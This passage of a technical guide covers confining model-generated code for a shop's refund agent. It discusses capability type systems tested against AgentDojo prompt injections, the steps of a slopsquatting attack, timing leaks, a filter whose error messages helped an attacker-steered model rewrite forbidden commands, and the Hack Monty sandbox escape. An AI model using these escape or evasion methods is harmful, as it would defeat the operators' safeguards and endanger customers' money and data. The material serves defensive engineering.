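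This removes the need for a separate allowlist, but makes it easy to widen permissions by accident. A developer who adds a helper function at the top of the file may give every `agent` call below access to it, and few programmers are used to treating where they put a function as a security decision.

LACUNA accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. If the model writes one line that subtracts 50 from a balance and another that returns text where the host expects a number, the balance doesn't change. LACUNA also lets a trusted local model read the protected data and then write code inside `map`. The processing can then depend on the contents of, for example, a protected contract, while the compiler still prevents that code from sending anything out.

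Generated code can contain further `agent` calls, which the compiler checks in the same way. LACUNA can also allow `eval`, because it sends the new text through the same compiler under the same rules.

LACUNA's results are weaker than TACIT's. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls over 392 τ²-bench tasks, though they call the two "on par". A smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with tool calls. The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's code on retail tasks and 89% of Gemini's on the hardest domain. None of the rejected code ran, but an agent is of little use to customers if it can't get its code accepted.

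### Both systems on AgentDojo

TACIT's safety experiment used a purpose-built project. For a broader test, both groups adapted AgentDojo's four standard sets of tasks and compared their results with those of CaMeL, a 2025 run-time system with its own interpreter for part of Python. In TACIT's version, functions that read emails, files or reviews mostly return wrapped data. Instructions planted in that data reach the agent's model only if something unwraps it. The table gives the share of tasks completed under attack, with about 950 attacks per row.

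| System and model | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
| TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| LACUNA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
| CaMeL, o4-mini-high | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| TACIT, o4-mini-high | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
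| LACUNA, o4-mini-high | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's task completion as comparable to CaMeL's. That is reasonable for banking, but with o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed 28.5 percentage points more of the workspace tasks and 21 points more of the Slack tasks than TACIT. By contrast, CaMeL completed only 1.4% of the travel tasks with Gemini. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle wrapped data better.

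The only attack counted as successful against TACIT was a scoring error. An attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and the benchmark counted this as a success for the attacker because it searched only for the other hotel's name. Zhao and colleagues state that an attacker may still get the model to misuse a capability that is in scope and that the task legitimately needs. The eight successful attacks against LACUNA fit this limit.

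### Where the guarantee stops

Types don't show whether an action is right. A Scala program can refund the wrong order with a correctly typed call, so `issue_refund` still needs its own checks.

Pure functions can also leak secrets through their running time. A function inside `map` could run longer for some secrets than for others, and the agent could observe how long the call takes. Odersky and colleagues mention a leak of a single bit, but several such leaks can together reveal a whole value. A cost below $1,000, in whole cents, has 100,000 possible values, so 17 bits are enough to identify it. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest capping loops whose length depends on a secret, removing precise clocks and padding sensitive operations to their longest running time. Removing the program's clock isn't enough if the agent can time the whole call from outside, so the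 host would have to delay every result to a fixed moment, making each call as slow as the slowest one.

External commands are a larger gap, because Scala's rules don't apply inside a program that Scala starts. Odersky and colleagues advise allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox. One of their examples, the build tool `sbt`, is questionable because it runs code from a project's build files, which a coding agent can often edit.

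Run-time labels are more useful here. FLOWSH, the shell that Kim and colleagues built at Microsoft, runs each command in a sandbox and records which files and servers it reads from. It holds back file changes until the command finishes, then applies them if the policy allows them all. If any change breaks the policy, the user has to approve or reject all the command's changes as a group. FLOWSH checks network requests before sending them because they can't be undone. It also saves the labels with the files, so a secret copied to another file is still treated as secret in the next session.

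Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety. FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower on office work and 9.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench. In separate tests without approvals, none of 19 attack cases succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

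TACIT also depends on the compiler, the capability library, the runtime and the trusted model working correctly, and the trusted model must not retain information from one request while answering another. Computer-checked proofs cover the core of capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no proof for safe mode as a whole. Such a proof wouldn't cover mistakes in modules marked `@assumeSafe`.

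Moving to an experimental form of Scala would be a large change for the shop to make just to protect one number. The host can instead offer `discount_allowed(order_id)`, which looks up the supplier's cost and returns only yes or no. The customer may learn that the margin was high enough, but the shop has chosen to reveal that one bit, and the program never receives the cost. Flow control is worth its complexity when a program must both work with confidential text and send something out, as when an agent compares contracts and emails a partner about the delivery dates.

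## Handling invented functions, partial runs and endless loops

`make_tools` gives each program three functions, but a model may still call one that it has made up. Suppose the customer with three recent orders also asks the shop to cancel the last one, and the model writes this:

```python
for order in find_orders():
    drop = order["price_paid"] - get_price(order["item"])
    if drop > 0:
        issue_refund(order["id"], drop)
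    if order["id"] == "order-3":
        cancel_order(order["id"])
```

The program calls `cancel_order`, which does not exist. If the engine looks up names only when the program reaches them, the program pays the $12 refund on the first order, finds nothing due on the second and stops with an error on the third. The allowlist has worked, since no unlisted function has run, but the shop has paid a refund, the third order is still active and the customer has had no reply. Monty looks up names this way and, as Pydantic documents, raises a `NameError` inside the program. Because this is an ordinary Python error, a carelessly written program might catch it and report that it had cancelled the order.

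Coding agents often rely on things that don't exist. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs and found at least one such action in 43.9% of them. Most involved missing files or Python modules, so invented functions are probably rarer where the prompt describes the available files, modules and functions. Recovering took a median of three further steps and 22,400 tokens. In 30.3% of the traced cases, the agent never retried the failed action, so a partly completed job may well stay incomplete.

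### Checking names and types first

An engine that resolves all free names before execution avoids this partial run because it rejects the program before any refund is paid. The check is exact for names in the source because the host has the whole table.

An agent with a shell is harder to check. Before an action runs, Shan and colleagues' tool, StateMirror, works out which files, modules and arguments it needs and looks for them. The check takes a median of 1.5 ms. In tests, 94% of StateMirror's warnings were correct, but judging by its scores, it missed about 28% of the faulty actions, partly because it lets an action through when it can't determine what the action needs.

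Type checking covers names and more. The developer writes *stubs*, which are declarations without code:

```python
def find_orders() -> list[dict]: ...
def get_price(item: str) -> int: ...
def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: int) -> str: ...
```

Monty includes a type checker, which Pydantic's *Type Checking* describes as off by default. When it is on, a program that calls `cancel_order`, or passes a number to `get_price`, never starts. The host can send the checker's error message back to the model. It can also include the checker's type stubs in the prompt to show the model which functions exist.

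Type checking accounts for almost all of the 4.8 ms that Pydantic measured for a small program in an early version of Monty. Across the shop's 10,000 programs, that comes to 48 seconds a day. A single extra call to the model takes seconds, so the check saves time if it prevents even a few dozen failed runs.

A program that passes the check can still fail halfway. The stubs above define an order only as a dictionary, so the checker accepts a misspelled field name. More detailed stubs could catch that. The checker doesn't examine text that a program runs with `eval` or `exec`, and it accepts a few modules, such as `io`, that Monty lacks at run time. The price database could also go down after the first refund, which no check of the source can detect in advance.

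### Holding effects back until the end

The host can also let the program run but delay its effects. `issue_refund` would make its usual checks, add the refund to a queue and return. The host would contact the payment service only after the program had ended normally. If the program stopped at `cancel_order`, or because `get_price` failed, the host would discard the queue. The host could also check the whole queue before paying, for example by sending an unusually large total to a manager for review.

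Varda and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for files. A generated program plans several edits and applies them together. If one write fails, Cloudflare's library undoes the earlier ones, which it can do because it controls the storage. The shop can't count on undoing a refund, because it doesn't control the payment service.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats effects differently according to whether the host can delay or undo them. An agent that books a trip reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately, because it needs the providers' answers and can cancel later. The confirmation email can't be recalled, so Atomix holds it until all the bookings succeed. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. Cancelling doesn't fully undo a booking, since the hotel may charge a fee and other people may already have seen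 the room as taken.

In a test on 30 customer-service tasks, Mohammadi and colleagues gave each call a 30% chance of failing. Agents using Atomix finished 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or unfinished effects. With six of the alternatives, agents finished 0 to 7%, but with one that saved the agent's progress and replayed it, they finished 53%. In a sample of 30, that is no real difference from Atomix. In a separate test, Atomix sent all 500 valid emails and none of 500 invalid ones. This works only if the developer has classified the email function correctly.

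Holding effects back also lets the host judge a task as a whole. *Cordon* (2026) applies this to security and stopped all 45 of its risky workflows before any forbidden effect became permanent. Defences that act at other points stopped 14, though these were the paper's own adaptations.

A queue has drawbacks too. The program can't use the payment service's answer, so it shouldn't tell the customer that the money has been sent. Sending the queued refunds can also fail partway, if the service accepts the first of three and then goes down. Mohammadi and colleagues consider this kind of partial failure unavoidable when the effects go to separate services.

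### Making calls safe to repeat

The `once_key` in `issue_refund` already lets the host try again without paying twice, so after the error at `cancel_order`, the model can write a corrected program that starts from the first order.

Repeat-safe calls don't undo anything, and they help only if somebody retries. They can also preserve a mistake. If the first program refunded $10 instead of $12, the corrected program would request a $12 refund and get the old $10 result, because the key depends only on the order. Staff would have to refund the other $2 themselves.

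The table compares the remedies for three failures. In the last one, the program refunds the right amount, $12, on the wrong order.

| Remedy | `cancel_order` is missing | `get_price` fails on the third order | $12 goes to `order-2` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up all names first | Nothing paid | $12 already paid | Wrong refund paid |
| Type-check against stubs | Nothing paid | $12 already paid | Wrong refund paid |
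| Queue and pay at the end | Nothing paid | Nothing paid | Wrong refund paid |
| Make calls safe to repeat | $12 paid, but only once | $12 paid, but only once | Wrong refund paid |

None of these checks catches a refund for the wrong order. `issue_refund("order-2", 1200)` calls a real function with a string and a whole number, the order belongs to the customer, and the amount is below every limit. The call also uses up the key for that order, so a later refund for a price drop on the same item would not be paid.

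Such errors are common enough to have their own categories in the seven-type classification of tool-use errors that *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises. A stub check can catch invented function names, wrong argument names and wrong argument types, but not wrong values or missing calls. When a request lacks a necessary detail, models tend to make up a plausible value instead of asking. The best protection is to let the program choose fewer values. With `refund_price_drop(order_id)`, the host would find that the second item's price hadn't fallen and refuse the refund.

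For the shop, type checking followed by a queue, with `once_key` on each payment, covers the first two failures at little cost.

### Helpful guesses that break the boundary

When a program calls an unknown function, it is safer for the engine to suggest the permitted function with the most similar name in an error message, and let the model decide whether to use it, than to substitute that function automatically. Suppose a model wants to check whether a refund is allowed and invents `can_refund(order["id"], drop)`. The closest name in the table of permitted functions is `issue_refund`, which takes the same arguments, so automatic substitution would issue the refund instead of checking whether it is allowed. The suggestion should come only from the program's own table, since a hint about `close_account` would reveal a function the program can't use.

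Another shortcut is to search the host's global names when the table has no match, so that developers needn't register every small helper. The shop's host may well contain a `cancel_order` that staff use and that accepts any customer's order, and the generated program could then call it without any check on who owns the order. This fallback effectively puts everything in that part of the host's code on the allowlist, including functions added later. According to Pydantic's *Built-in functions*, Monty avoids the equivalent problem with Python's own functions by raising an error for any it doesn't implement and never looking for them in a host Python.

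Installing a missing package is riskier still, because it brings in code from strangers. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) explains that a Python package can run its own code during installation. If the host installs the package, that code runs with the host's authority, outside the engine's limits, before the generated program starts. Cloudflare offers a tool that fetches npm packages for generated programs, and those packages run inside the isolate. A malicious package could then use only what the program can use, but at the shop that would include `issue_refund`.

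### Invented packages and who registers them

Models sometimes invent package names when they write code. Spracklen and colleagues measured this in 16 models from 2023 and 2024, using 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Invented packages made up 3.6 to 5.0% of the package mentions. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was in the middle at 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed at this level. The best rate was almost the same as the 3.59% that Spracklen and colleagues found for GPT-4 Turbo. These figures come from the November 2026 version of the paper, in which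 Churilov checked every name against the live registries and lowered the earlier estimates by about a fifth. Many of the names first counted as invented came from correct `import` statements for packages whose module has a different name.

Small models still invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 39.2% for a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, and all eight models it tested invented some packages. A developer who runs a small model locally can expect a much higher rate than Churilov reported.

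An attacker can exploit these names through a practice known as *slopsquatting*:

1. The attacker asks popular models many programming questions and collects the package names that don't exist. Churilov estimates that a large search costs about $1,160.
2. The attacker uploads a malicious package under one of those names. PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript, accept uploads from anyone with an email address and don't review a newcomer's first one.
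3. Later, a model suggests the same name to somebody else, whose software installs the package and runs its code.

The attacker doesn't have to contact the victim. An attacker can also use one name to reach users of several models, since all five models in Churilov's test invented the same 104 names. Of these, 54 differed from a real package's name by one character, so someone reading the code could easily miss the error.

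So far, attackers seem to have used few of the invented package names. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of 2,282 names, or 1.1%, and at least one of those 25 packages contained malware. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time, with no detectable effect on registrations. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

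A case from January 2026 shows how quickly such a name can spread. According to DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack*, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security noticed AI tools recommending `react-codeshift`, which combines two real package names, and registered it first. Within weeks the name appeared in 237 GitHub repositories, and agents were trying to install it.

Checking that a package exists before installing it offers little protection, because a malicious package registered under an invented name also passes the check. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names that small local models suggested were already on PyPI, as low-quality squats or lookalikes. The host cannot leave the decision to an agent either. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* reports that agents are much better at spotting bad names than bad sources, and almost always install packages from untrusted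 registries.

If generated programs need packages, the developer should choose them beforehand, fix their versions and sources, and install them without the model's involvement. Importing any other package then fails in the same way as a call to `cancel_order`.

### What to put in an error message

A good error message reduces calls to the model. When StateMirror's warnings specified exactly what was missing, agents corrected 95.0% of the faulty actions in a controlled test and 97.8% in live runs. On 79 tasks affected by such errors, the warnings cut running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%. STELP's repair loop and TACIT's retries also depend on such messages.

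For the refund program, a useful message would be "line 6: `cancel_order` is not available; you may call `find_orders`, `get_price` and `issue_refund`." If the program has already issued refunds, the message should list them, because otherwise the model may write its next program as if nothing had happened. The host should also limit the model to two or three attempts, after which a person can take over. This task needs a person anyway, because none of the three functions can cancel an order.

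The same explanations can help an attacker. In *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) found that in one class of attack, a text filter's error messages led a model steered by an attacker to rewrite forbidden commands, and it succeeded slightly more often than with no filter. Enforcement in the operating system blocked these attacks.

Feedback helps a model get past a filter because the forbidden operation is still available, and the model only has to write the call in a way the filter doesn't recognise. If the engine has no binding for `close_account` and the developer has closed the indirect routes, rewriting the call achieves nothing, and the error message only confirms that the function isn't available.

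In Monty, when a host function raises an error, its type and message reach the program, but the host's traceback doesn't. An unedited database error may contain a server address or part of a query, so each host function should catch such errors, record the details in the host's log, and raise a short error of its own.

### Limits on memory, time and depth

A program can use only permitted functions and still occupy the machine indefinitely. Pydantic's *Resource Limits* lists these main limits for Monty:

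| Limit | Default | When a program reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | None | It stops and can't catch the error |
| Execution time | None | It stops and can't catch the error |
| Recursion | 1,000 nested calls | It gets an error that it can catch |
| Host calls | 1,000 per session | It stops and can't catch the error |

The host can change the last two but can't switch them off. If a program could catch the time-limit error, it could put its endless loop inside a `try` statement and carry on. Excessive recursion is less serious because the call that went too deep has already failed, and the program can continue safely.

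Monty estimates how much memory many results will need before creating them, so `'x' * 10**12`, which would need a terabyte, fails immediately. Other operations may briefly exceed the limit before Monty detects this, and a large enough excess kills the worker process. The limit counts only the memory the interpreter requests, which is part of what the process uses, so the developer should also set a somewhat higher limit in the operating system.

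Time limits are approximate too. According to Pydantic's *Resource limits*, the interpreter's main loop checks the clock only at every 256th instruction, and some built-in operations don't check it at all. The host therefore also measures time and kills any worker that overruns by more than a grace period, one second by default. Parsing and compiling don't count towards the program's execution time, so a separate cap on how deeply the source can be nested limits that stage.

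### Why a paused clock needs a cap on calls

Monty's execution clock stops while the program waits for the host, so a slow price database doesn't make a legitimate program fail. But this also means that an execution limit alone does little to restrict how long a program can keep the host busy.

Suppose the limit is one second and a program does nothing but call `get_price` in an endless loop. Each round takes 10 microseconds in the interpreter and 50 ms in the host. The clock counts only the 10 microseconds, so the program can make

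1 s ÷ 10 µs = 100,000 calls

before it reaches the limit. The host meanwhile spends

100,000 × 50 ms = 5,000 s,

or about 83 minutes, answering them. One message from one customer would also have sent 100,000 queries to the price database. With Monty's default cap of 1,000 host calls, the program stops after at most 50 seconds, when its execution clock shows only a hundredth of a second.

Let *T* be the execution limit, *e* the execution time per call and *h* the host's time per call. Without a cap on calls, the total time can reach *T* + (*T*/*e*)*h*, which an attacker can increase by reducing *e*. With a cap of *N* calls, the total can't exceed *T* + *Nh*, whatever the program does between calls.

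Monty's other deadlines don't solve this. One limits execution time between two host calls, and another limits the real time the worker may take to respond, but Pydantic warns that both restart after each host call. In the example, neither would ever measure more than a few microseconds.

The cap can be much lower for the refund program, which calls `find_orders` once and makes at most two calls per order. Monty also counts each lookup of a host name, which adds about three. A cap of 100 would be enough for 48 orders and would limit the loop above to five seconds. That time limit depends on *h*, so `get_price` and `issue_refund` need their own timeouts in case the database or the payment service never responds.

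Sleeping needs a limit for the same reason. A sleeping program uses no execution time. By default, Monty lets each sleep last up to ten seconds and counts it as a host call, so a thousand ten-second sleeps would occupy a worker for nearly three hours. The host can cap the total or make every sleep return immediately, which suits the refund program because it doesn't need to wait.

The execution clock restarts with each program the host runs in a session, but the count of host calls continues until the session ends. If the shop gives every attempt a fresh session, both restart, so three attempts can use three times the allowed execution time and host calls.

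Pydantic advises discarding the session after a program reaches its memory or time limit, because the interpreter may have stopped in the middle of an operation and left its data inconsistent. Monty doesn't discard it automatically, and the next program may appear to run normally. Discarding the session doesn't reverse any refunds the program has already paid. If the shop queues its refunds, it can discard the queue at the same time.

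## Testing the boundary and adding a second one

A boundary whose design looks right can still fail because of a wrong setting, an upgrade or a bug in the engine. Before the shop lets customers' messages influence calls to `issue_refund`, somebody should try to break the boundary. The shop should also limit the damage a customer could do by breaking it later.

### List everything a program can reach

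Because a program may reach an unlisted function indirectly, the tester needs a list of everything the program can reach. In a language with reflection, a script can produce most of this list. It starts with the objects in the table, reads every attribute of each, and repeats this with each new object until it finds no more. Some objects appear only after a call or an error, so the script should also call the functions and cause errors. For CEL or Starlark, a person can write the list from the documentation.

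The developer keeps the list with the source code, runs the script again at each upgrade and reviews the differences. Monty's growth from 13 standard modules to 32 would have shown up as at least 19 new entries. n8n's Python checker missed an attribute that Python 3.10 added to error objects, which would have shown up as one new entry.

A full list also shows how much a single allowlist entry lets in. Agenta, an open-source platform for building applications on language models, ran its users' code in RestrictedPython and wrongly allowlisted `numpy` as safe. DevGuard's *PYSEC-2026-6* (2026) rates the severity of the resulting escape at 9.9 out of 10. A full list of what that one-word entry exposes would run to many pages, which would at least have shown a reviewer how much there was to check.

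### Test what the engine must refuse

Every function and construct that the engine withholds should have a test. The developer can generate the tests for functions from the host's own code, so that a function somebody adds next year gets one automatically:

```python
def test_withheld_functions():
    for name in host_functions - set(table):
        assert run("f = " + name).error == "NameError"
    assert run(refund_program).error is None
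```

`run` executes a program with the production settings and reports how it ended. The test programs only read each name, because calling `close_account()` with no arguments would fail even if the function were reachable, and the test would wrongly pass. The last line catches an engine that blocks everything.

Each withheld construct and each resource limit gets its own short test program. Willison's coding agent found in May that Monty's limits on time, memory and recursion worked as advertised, but the shop still needs to test that it has turned on the time and memory limits.

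These tests cover only the failures somebody thought of. To find others, testers feed the engine random programs, a method called *fuzzing*. Random characters rarely get past the parser, so testers generate the programs from the language's grammar. They record a finding when a program crashes the worker or sends the host a call for a function outside the table. For an engine that imitates Python, they can also run each program in CPython and compare the results. Most differences will be harmless, but some may come from corrupted memory.

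### Attack the host functions and the checks

The engine's developers can't test `issue_refund`, because the shop wrote it. The shop's tests should call it with a negative amount, zero, an enormous number, `True`, the text `"12"` and another customer's order number. According to Pydantic, Monty gives the host a read-only stand-in for an object whose class the program defined, so the tests should include one of these too.

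The $100 limit depends on earlier calls, so testing single calls isn't enough. A better test connects the function to a fake payment service and makes thousands of random sequences of calls. After each one, it checks that the total is at most $100, that no order has received more than its price, and that every order belongs to the customer. Some of the calls should overlap.

The tester also has to break the checks. A check should *fail closed*, meaning that the host refuses the action if the check crashes or returns no result. The tester takes the order database offline, deletes the allowlist, kills the worker halfway through a program, and replaces each check with one that raises an error. In each case the fake payment service should receive nothing. Monty's imports fail closed. Pydantic explains that if the host's code for supplying a module raises an error, the import fails and Monty doesn't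 look for a file of the same name.

### Hack Monty, round 1

The best public evidence on how well such a boundary holds comes from a series of bounties on Monty. *Hack Monty* (Colvin, 2026) offered $5,000 on April 20 to anyone who could read a secret file or environment variable on a public server. The server ran any Python code people sent, "with no sandbox beyond Monty itself".

It received almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 addresses, and people sent in 65 claims. In less than 48 hours, Owen Kwan of Veria Labs had run his own code on the server and read the environment variable.

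The winning program needed no unlisted function. It exploited two errors in the interpreter, which Pydantic described in a postmortem in May. Rust normally prevents memory errors by letting a program either share a piece of data or change it, but not both at once. Python objects refer to one another so freely that an interpreter can't easily follow this rule. Rust's built-in ways around it are slower and complicate the code, so Monty's developers wrote their own workaround using `unsafe`, a keyword that allows operations the compiler can't check. The code was correct only if an object never changed type while something was using it.

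The other error was in the garbage collector, the part of the interpreter that frees the memory of unused objects. Monty's collector starts from a set of objects known to be in use, called *roots*, follows every reference from them, and frees whatever it doesn't reach. The roots left out an object that an operation was still using. The collector could free that object, and an object of the attacker's choosing could take its place in memory. The unsafe code would then treat the new object as the original.

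Without the unsafe code, the collector's mistake would probably have caused a crash or a wrong result, but not an escape. Pydantic fixed the flaw in version 0.0.16 by adding to the roots every object the unsafe code depends on, and then audited the remaining unsafe blocks again.

The developers had written down the conditions that the unsafe code relied on and had run the code in Miri, a tool that detects illegal memory operations. But Miri detects only errors that occur during a test run, and the written conditions didn't cover a faulty garbage collector. One remedy is to fuzz a build that collects garbage after almost every operation, which makes a missing root much more likely to cause an error during testing.

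The flaw in this case was in the engine beneath a correct allowlist. The refusal tests above would all have passed, and a review of the reachable objects would have found no problem. Reviewing the list therefore can't replace reviewing the engine. Developers who upgrade Monty should know the two areas where Pydantic says changes need careful security review: memory management and the code that confines mounted directories.

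Stanislav Fort of AISLE received $300 for finding a flaw on the host's side. The server gave programs a simulated filesystem, but files written by one program remained there for the next. Somebody wrote a fake secret file, and several people read it and thought they had won. Colvin blamed the filesystem's interface, which he had designed and then misused. At the shop, the same mistake would let one customer's program leave data for another's, which is a good reason to create the three functions anew for each program.

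### Rounds 2 and 3

*Hack Monty 2* (Colvin, 2026) doubled the prize to $10,000 on May 30. Pydantic shared the cost with Hugging Face and Prefect, whose software runs Monty by default. According to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, nobody escaped or read either secret this time. People reported crashes, gaps in the resource limits and differences from CPython, but Pydantic paid no bounty.

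Round 3 ran for the rest of August with up to $20,000 on offer. According to the rules in Pydantic's *Hack Monty* (2026), each connection had its own worker process, limited to 10 MiB of memory and five seconds of execution, but "no second sandbox". This time Pydantic also offered money for crashing the server around the workers or for reaching a file outside a mounted directory.

Pydantic hasn't published a result for Round 3 alongside its account of the first two rounds. *Agent Sandboxes*, its page for the hosted version of Monty, says only that the round ran through August. Pydantic has released version 1, which it had promised for after the round. The earlier *monty 0.0.21* still called the interpreter "not ready for prime time". The release of version 1 suggests that no known escape remained open, but somebody may have found a flaw, as in Round 1, that Pydantic fixed beforehand.

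### What a bounty without a winner shows

Round 2 is evidence in Monty's favour. Skilled people had broken the same target within two days in April, and they then had about two months and twice the money to do it again. If another flaw had been as easy to find, somebody would probably have found it.

How much the result should reassure a developer depends on how likely the round was to find a flaw that existed. Suppose the developer thought beforehand that there was an even chance of an exploitable flaw, and that the round would find such a flaw 60% of the time. After a round without an escape, the chance that there is one falls to

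(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%.

If the round would have found it only 20% of the time, the chance is still 44%.

The number of requests is weak evidence about that probability. Pydantic described "over a million attacks" in Round 1, but the 1.5 million requests came from 650 addresses, about 2,300 each, so most were probably automated. A single program could also need several requests, because the server paused at every host call and waited for an answer. Pydantic conceded in its Round 2 announcement that the requests don't cover every possible attack.

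The terms also limit what the results show. The Round 2 rules offered no reward for crashes and prohibited overloading the server, so the round is poor evidence about endless loops and memory exhaustion. A researcher who expects a 5% chance of success can justify about $1,000 of work for a $20,000 prize, while a criminal might earn far more from an escape in a widely used product. Pydantic has also released new versions of Monty since the rounds, though it now runs a continuous bounty that covers them. None of the rounds tested `issue_refund`.

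### A process, a container and no network

Monty's move to worker processes after Round 1 changes what an escape is worth. In April the secret was an environment variable of the process that ran the attacker's code, and a worker's empty environment wouldn't contain it. Each further step takes away something else:

| Where the program runs | What it can reach if it escapes |
|---|---|
| Inside the host's process | The payment key, customer data in memory and every host function |
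| In a worker process with an empty environment | The application's files and network, with its operating-system privileges |
| In a separate container with no network | The container's own files, and the kernel it shares with other containers |
| In a virtual machine | That machine's own kernel and files |

An escaped program can also send requests to the host, as the worker normally does. But the host looks up each function in its own table, so a request for `close_account` fails. The checks in `issue_refund` still apply because they run in the host. One escaped program can therefore get at most $100 this way, provided the host keeps everything else out of the worker's reach.

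The host must therefore treat the worker's messages as hostile. Besides carrying false arguments, a message could exhaust the host's memory even if it is well within the size limit. Pydantic's *Worker execution (monty subprocess, monty-pool, Monty/AsyncMonty)* explains that a list element that takes about four bytes in a message can take 88 bytes in the host's memory. Monty's client counts the expanded size while it decodes a message and discards the worker if the total is too high.

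Pydantic warns that Monty doesn't check where a snapshot came from, so a shop that saves a paused refund program overnight should sign the snapshot or store it where nobody else can write. The developer should also give the exact path of the worker program, since otherwise changing an environment variable can change which program runs as the sandbox.

A container or virtual machine protects the application's files and network, which the empty environment leaves exposed. The shop could run the worker pool in its own small container, with a single connection for forwarding the three calls to the main application. Pydantic's *Monty* describes a commercial server that runs the same workers remotely, isolated by the operating system. The same client can also connect to a remote worker that runs ordinary CPython with no sandbox, in which case the container is the only protection.

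A ban on network access has to cover the machine's own services. Another Pydantic tool, `mcp-run-python`, ran generated Python inside the JavaScript runtime Deno, which was supposed to isolate it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25904* (2026) explains that the configuration let programs contact `localhost`, the address programs use to reach others on the same machine, so hostile code could send requests to internal servers. For a related flaw in the same tool, GCVE's *GHSA-pfv4-wmph-5gc6* (2026) recommends a separate container as one remedy. The developer also has to test the outer boundary's own allowlist.

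### Replace workers between customers

Pydantic's *Pools* cites the risk of a compromised worker as a reason to replace workers regularly. With the default of 1,000 sessions per worker and 10,000 programs a day, a worker would serve for almost two and a half hours and, if compromised, could spy on or alter up to 999 later sessions. If each session ran in a fresh process, a compromised worker couldn't affect any later sessions. The pool can keep unused workers ready, so customers needn't wait for them to start.

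Replacing the worker doesn't undo changes an escaped program made elsewhere on the machine. Monty kills only the worker when it exceeds its time limit, because a confined program can't start other processes. An escaped program can, and Pydantic notes that any process it started would keep running. Deleting the container removes that process and any changed files along with the worker.

### Splitting the sandbox into layers

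The second boundary can also be inside the sandbox. Cappos and colleagues built Repy around a small kernel that offers 32 functions, such as opening a file or a network connection. Nearly everything else, including module imports and XML parsing, runs in layers above the kernel. Each layer receives its functions from the layer below and can't gain stronger ones, so an attacker who takes over the XML parser gets no functions more powerful than those the user's program already had.

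To test the idea, Cappos and colleagues took a published collection of security bugs in Java and asked what each would do if the faulty component were part of Repy. Three of them classified the bugs independently and then settled their disagreements. Their table covers 36 bugs:

| Effect in Repy | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Prevented | 14 |
| Only an error or a hang | 3 |
| Allowed, because Repy's network policy permits it | 5 |
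| Unclear, or no equivalent in Repy | 14 |

Cappos and colleagues conclude that Repy would probably contain most of the bugs. This holds for the 22 bugs with a clear answer, since Repy contains 17 of them. Of the 14 most serious bugs, which let an attacker run arbitrary code, it prevents six, and the other eight have no clear answer. The researchers were also judging their own design, so their result is better evidence for the principle than for any exact percentage.

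The layers add little delay. A call across a boundary took 6 to 15 microseconds on a 2010 desktop computer, so the refund program, which makes at most seven such calls, would take about a tenth of a millisecond longer.

The shop can apply the principle without Repy. If a program needs to parse a supplier's web page, the developer can run the parser in a separate worker that has no host functions or keys and returns the text it extracts. This is safer than wrapping a parsing library in a host function, as Pydantic did with Beautiful Soup, because a bug in the wrapped library would run with the host's authority on untrusted text.

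Layers above the interpreter wouldn't have stopped the winner of Round 1, because the flaw was in the interpreter. Cappos and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in Repy's memory safety would also let an attacker run arbitrary code. The shop needs the separate process and the container to guard against such flaws.

### Is an embedded engine enough?

An engine inside the host's process is fast and needs no servers or containers, which is why Prefect chose Monty. Supporters of this approach can also point out that a container is often a weak boundary. If the container holds the access keys and an open network connection, a program can do serious harm without escaping, whereas an engine that exposes only three functions gives the program neither. Each outer layer also adds settings that somebody can get wrong, as with `localhost`.

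These are good arguments for having the engine, but not for relying on it alone. Prefect says in Pydantic's announcement that with an embedded engine "a sandbox escape is a host compromise". Pydantic's move to worker processes is stronger evidence. It made the move mainly because of crashes, and an engine that hostile input can crash is hard to trust as the only barrier.

Some generated programs don't need a virtual machine. A CEL expression that only filters a list, and that a company's own staff wrote with a model's help, can reasonably run inside the application. So can a small script on a developer's own laptop, if that developer would have run it anyway. But if an engine failure would harm anyone other than the person who asked for the program, the program needs at least a separate process with an empty environment. Programs that strangers can influence also need a container or virtual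 machine with no network access.

The shop needs the container as well as the engine because its customers are strangers. The container can't replace the engine because it can't distinguish a $12 refund from a $100 one, or `find_orders` from `close_account`.

### Review checklist

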